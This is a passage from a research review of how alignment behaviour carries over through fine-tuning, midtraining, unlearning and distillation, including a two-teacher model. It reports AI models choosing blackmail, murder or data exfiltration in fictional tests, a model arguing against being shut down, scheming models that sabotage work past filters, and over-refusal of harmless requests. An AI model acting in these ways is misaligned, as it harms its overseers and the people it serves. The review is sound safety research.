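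A much smaller dataset did equally well, with 3 million tokens compared with 85 million in the largest set of scenarios. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the advice format alone did not explain the success.

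Training on the advice data also improved behaviour on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorts to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

These datasets differed in quality and subject as well as in whether they gave reasons. In a simpler experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box every final answer, including for questions about gifts or technical problems. The table shows how often it did so outside mathematics.

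| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| The same, each with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| The same, each with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" | 94.5% |
| As in the row above, but without training on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The last row shows that the model did not need direct training on the boxed answers. After writing that it always uses a box, it tends to use one.

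The neutral sentence said only that the question was one of a larger set, and the researchers can't explain why it helped so much. The model may have learned to write this sentence before any answer and to treat it as a cue for a box. Other neutral sentences had weaker effects, some as low as 21.5%. Comparing the stated reason only with the bare examples would therefore exaggerate how much its meaning matters, although it still beat the best neutral sentence by 32 points.

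The same researchers found that more explicit reasons also strengthened concern for animals and a tendency to argue against being shut down. Stated reasons can therefore spread undesirable dispositions as well as good ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these fictional dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations that their tests don't cover.

### What later training can erase

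Developers often continue to train a model after teaching it how to behave. De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether harmless further training would undo the effect of Claude Opus's philosophical answers, described earlier. Training on those answers taught Qwen3-32B to see things in terms of impermanence, which reduced how often it chose, in fictional scenarios, murder or exfiltration (copying material out of a system without authorisation). The original model made these choices in roughly 40% to 46% of cases.

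The researchers compared two versions of the trained model. One had only been fine-tuned on the answers. The other had gone through *midtraining* before that fine-tuning, an intermediate stage in which the model learns from documents, in this case about the philosophy. Both were then fine-tuned further on the student's own answers to everyday requests. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement and the second had lost 39%. For example, if training had lowered misconduct from 42% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 38% and 22%. Scores on difficult science questions recovered over the same period, so a developer who checked only those scores would have thought the model was improving.

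Each version had only one run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is also unclear why the improvement disappeared. If the original Qwen model wrote the everyday answers, training on them may have passed its old disposition back to the student through imprinting, but ordinary forgetting would look the same. LoRA probably isn't the explanation, because in a related comparison, behaviour trained with LoRA survived about as well as behaviour trained by changing all the weights.

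OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, found that midtraining had a less lasting effect. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems making good choices and another on the same number about AI systems making bad choices. They gave a third copy no such documents. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

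On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies of the model ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good choices first. On most of the seven chat tests, however, documents about good choices and documents about bad choices led to similar scores, both at least as high as without any documents. On one chat test, the copy trained on bad choices behaved better than the one trained on good choices. The average results on tests with agents did not differ significantly. Perhaps any documents about alignment made the model more aware of the issue, which would explain why both kinds helped.

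Kutasov and colleagues report a more durable effect. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

The two studies tested durability under different conditions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents' lesson, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI's described AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action. OpenAI's result may also reflect narrow generalisation more than erasure, since the model may never have applied the lesson to the situations in the chat and agent tests.

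### Leaving a hidden ability behind

Incomplete copying can be useful when a teacher has an ability that developers want to remove. *Unlearning* methods try to remove such abilities but often only suppress them, so a little further training brings them back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new student would acquire a suppressed ability from its teacher.

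Researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. Two students then learned to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the English-only model. The same happened in a test with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

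A network whose ability depends on the product of two weights, *p* and *q*, shows how this can happen. One version has *p* = 5 and *q* = 0, and another has *p* = *q* = 0.1. The products are 0 and 0.01, so neither version shows much ability. If both are then trained towards a product of 1 using the squared error, the first step raises the product about 1,250 times as much in the first version, because *p* was already large and only *q* had to change.

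In practice, developers don't have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing unlearning methods to suppress the ability in an ordinary model, then distilled that model into a student that started with random weights. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did. A student was less resistant to relearning when its teacher's unlearning had gone badly, as with one method that left the teacher still solving 6.8% of the unwanted arithmetic problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

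Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise and β sets its strength. If α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model. Higher values damage the model more, which makes the hidden ability harder to recover but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% of the computation, and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

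The method worked less well in a test of removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. It made the knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining did.

### Choosing what the student learns from

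Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether a similar approach could remove bad tendencies. Suppose a company suspects that its highly capable model is misaligned. It could select the model's trajectories that show useful skills and no bad behaviour, and train a weaker, trusted model on them.

The argument depends on a difference in how the two models are trained. To make the first model capable, the company may have had to use tasks on which it learned to cheat. The company could not discard every attempt that involved cheating, because those attempts also taught useful skills. It can then train the second model on demonstrations of those skills from other tasks, where the first model behaves well, and discard any remaining bad examples. Distillation costs far less than the original reinforcement learning, so the company could also repeat it with different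 selections of examples.

The article describes several ways this could fail. A strong model might sabotage some of its work too subtly for a filter to detect. The original problem might have come from something other than bad examples, such as a general tendency of training to produce schemers (models that behave well only for strategic reasons). Even good trajectories might contain enough information about the strong model for the student to develop similar tendencies.

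Subliminal learning makes this last possibility a serious weakness. In the agent experiment described earlier, the filter removed every plan with a visibly destructive action, but the student still learned to delete things. The risk may be greatest in one of the article's main examples, where the company distils a model's skills back into the base model it came from. Subliminal learning has been most reliable when the teacher and student have the same starting point, as they do in that example.

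A student with random weights would avoid that condition, as in the unlearning experiments, but teaching it everything would take much more training. Choosing a different pretrained model takes less but may not be enough, since Tang and Yen's student models picked up harm avoidance or harm acceptance from teachers with other base models. The unlearning results don't settle the matter, because they concern abilities such as reading Korean, and a disposition may need a much smaller change in the student.

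### A separate teacher for alignment

Some developers now train a separate teacher model for alignment. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that learned from two teachers, both trained from the same earlier version of the model. The *agentic teacher* specialised in coding, reasoning and tool use, and the *alignment teacher* in safety, honesty about what it knows, following instructions and conversation.

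For part of the alignment teacher's safety training, a model that could see the safety policy wrote reasoning and answers. Another model rewrote the reasoning as general thinking about safety, and the teacher trained on the rewritten reasoning and the answers without the policy. This resembles Anthropic's use of reasons, although the report doesn't compare it with training on safe answers alone.

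The student was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on both teachers' training data and on text the teachers had written. It then went through on-policy distillation, in which the subject of each response determined which teacher graded it. The agentic teacher graded all the mathematics and coding, and the alignment teacher graded all the safety and conversation. In subjects such as instruction following, each teacher graded about half of the responses.

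| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| Questions on long documents (AA-LCR) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| Factual knowledge and abstention (AA-Omniscience) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to dispositions. Reflection AI had trained the alignment teacher to say when it didn't know an answer. The student scored slightly higher than that teacher on this test, although the agentic teacher scored close to zero.

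Safety changed more during distillation. Reinforcement learning had increased the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the student refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the teacher had before reinforcement learning and complied with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. The student therefore lost more than half of the teacher's gain in refusals, but also most of the teacher's excessive caution. In the final evaluation, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

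A student with two teachers might also learn to behave like one or the other depending on the kind of prompt, which Reflection AI calls *split-braining*. To test for this, the company put difficult reasoning problems into conversational prompts, and the student's reasoning did not get significantly worse. But while building the test, it found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed behaviour associated with the alignment teacher.

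The opposite case matters more for safety. A student might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out halfway through a long coding task, because that task resembles those the agentic teacher graded. But the safety training included some agentic tasks, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in other material, which should reduce this risk.

### Telling conduct apart from its cause

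A student can behave like its teacher without sharing what produces that behaviour. The two students that imitated the English-only model gave nearly identical outputs, and more questions of the same kind would not have shown the difference between them. Only further training revealed that one of them still had most of what it needed to handle Korean.

Changing a detail that shouldn't matter is one way to look for a difference in causes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a fictional scenario a name other than Claude, so its good conduct evidently depended in part on seeing itself as Claude. The models in the study also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

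Another approach is to find cases where two possible reasons lead to different choices. Suppose a teacher refuses to help with poisonings because they hurt people, while its student has only learned to refuse when it sees the word "poison". Both will refuse the obvious requests. But the student would also refuse a question about keeping a dog away from rat poison, and it would help with a poisoning if the request avoided the word. Ordinary safety tests contain some cases like these, but they rarely compare a student with its own teacher on them.

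A third test is to train the teacher and student further. Researchers could give both the same harmless fine-tuning and measure how quickly each loses its good behaviour, or train both towards bad behaviour and see which adopts it first. The result may depend on the training settings, so Lee and colleagues used several learning rates and judged each model by the one at which it relearned fastest. A large difference between teacher and student would suggest that different mechanisms produce the behaviour in each, particularly if the models are the same size. Similar results would be weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can be equally durable.

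If a small set of internal activations controls the teacher's refusals, researchers could also look for a counterpart in the student and test whether changing it affects the student's choices in the same way. This is easiest when the two models share a base model, because their activations are then more directly comparable.
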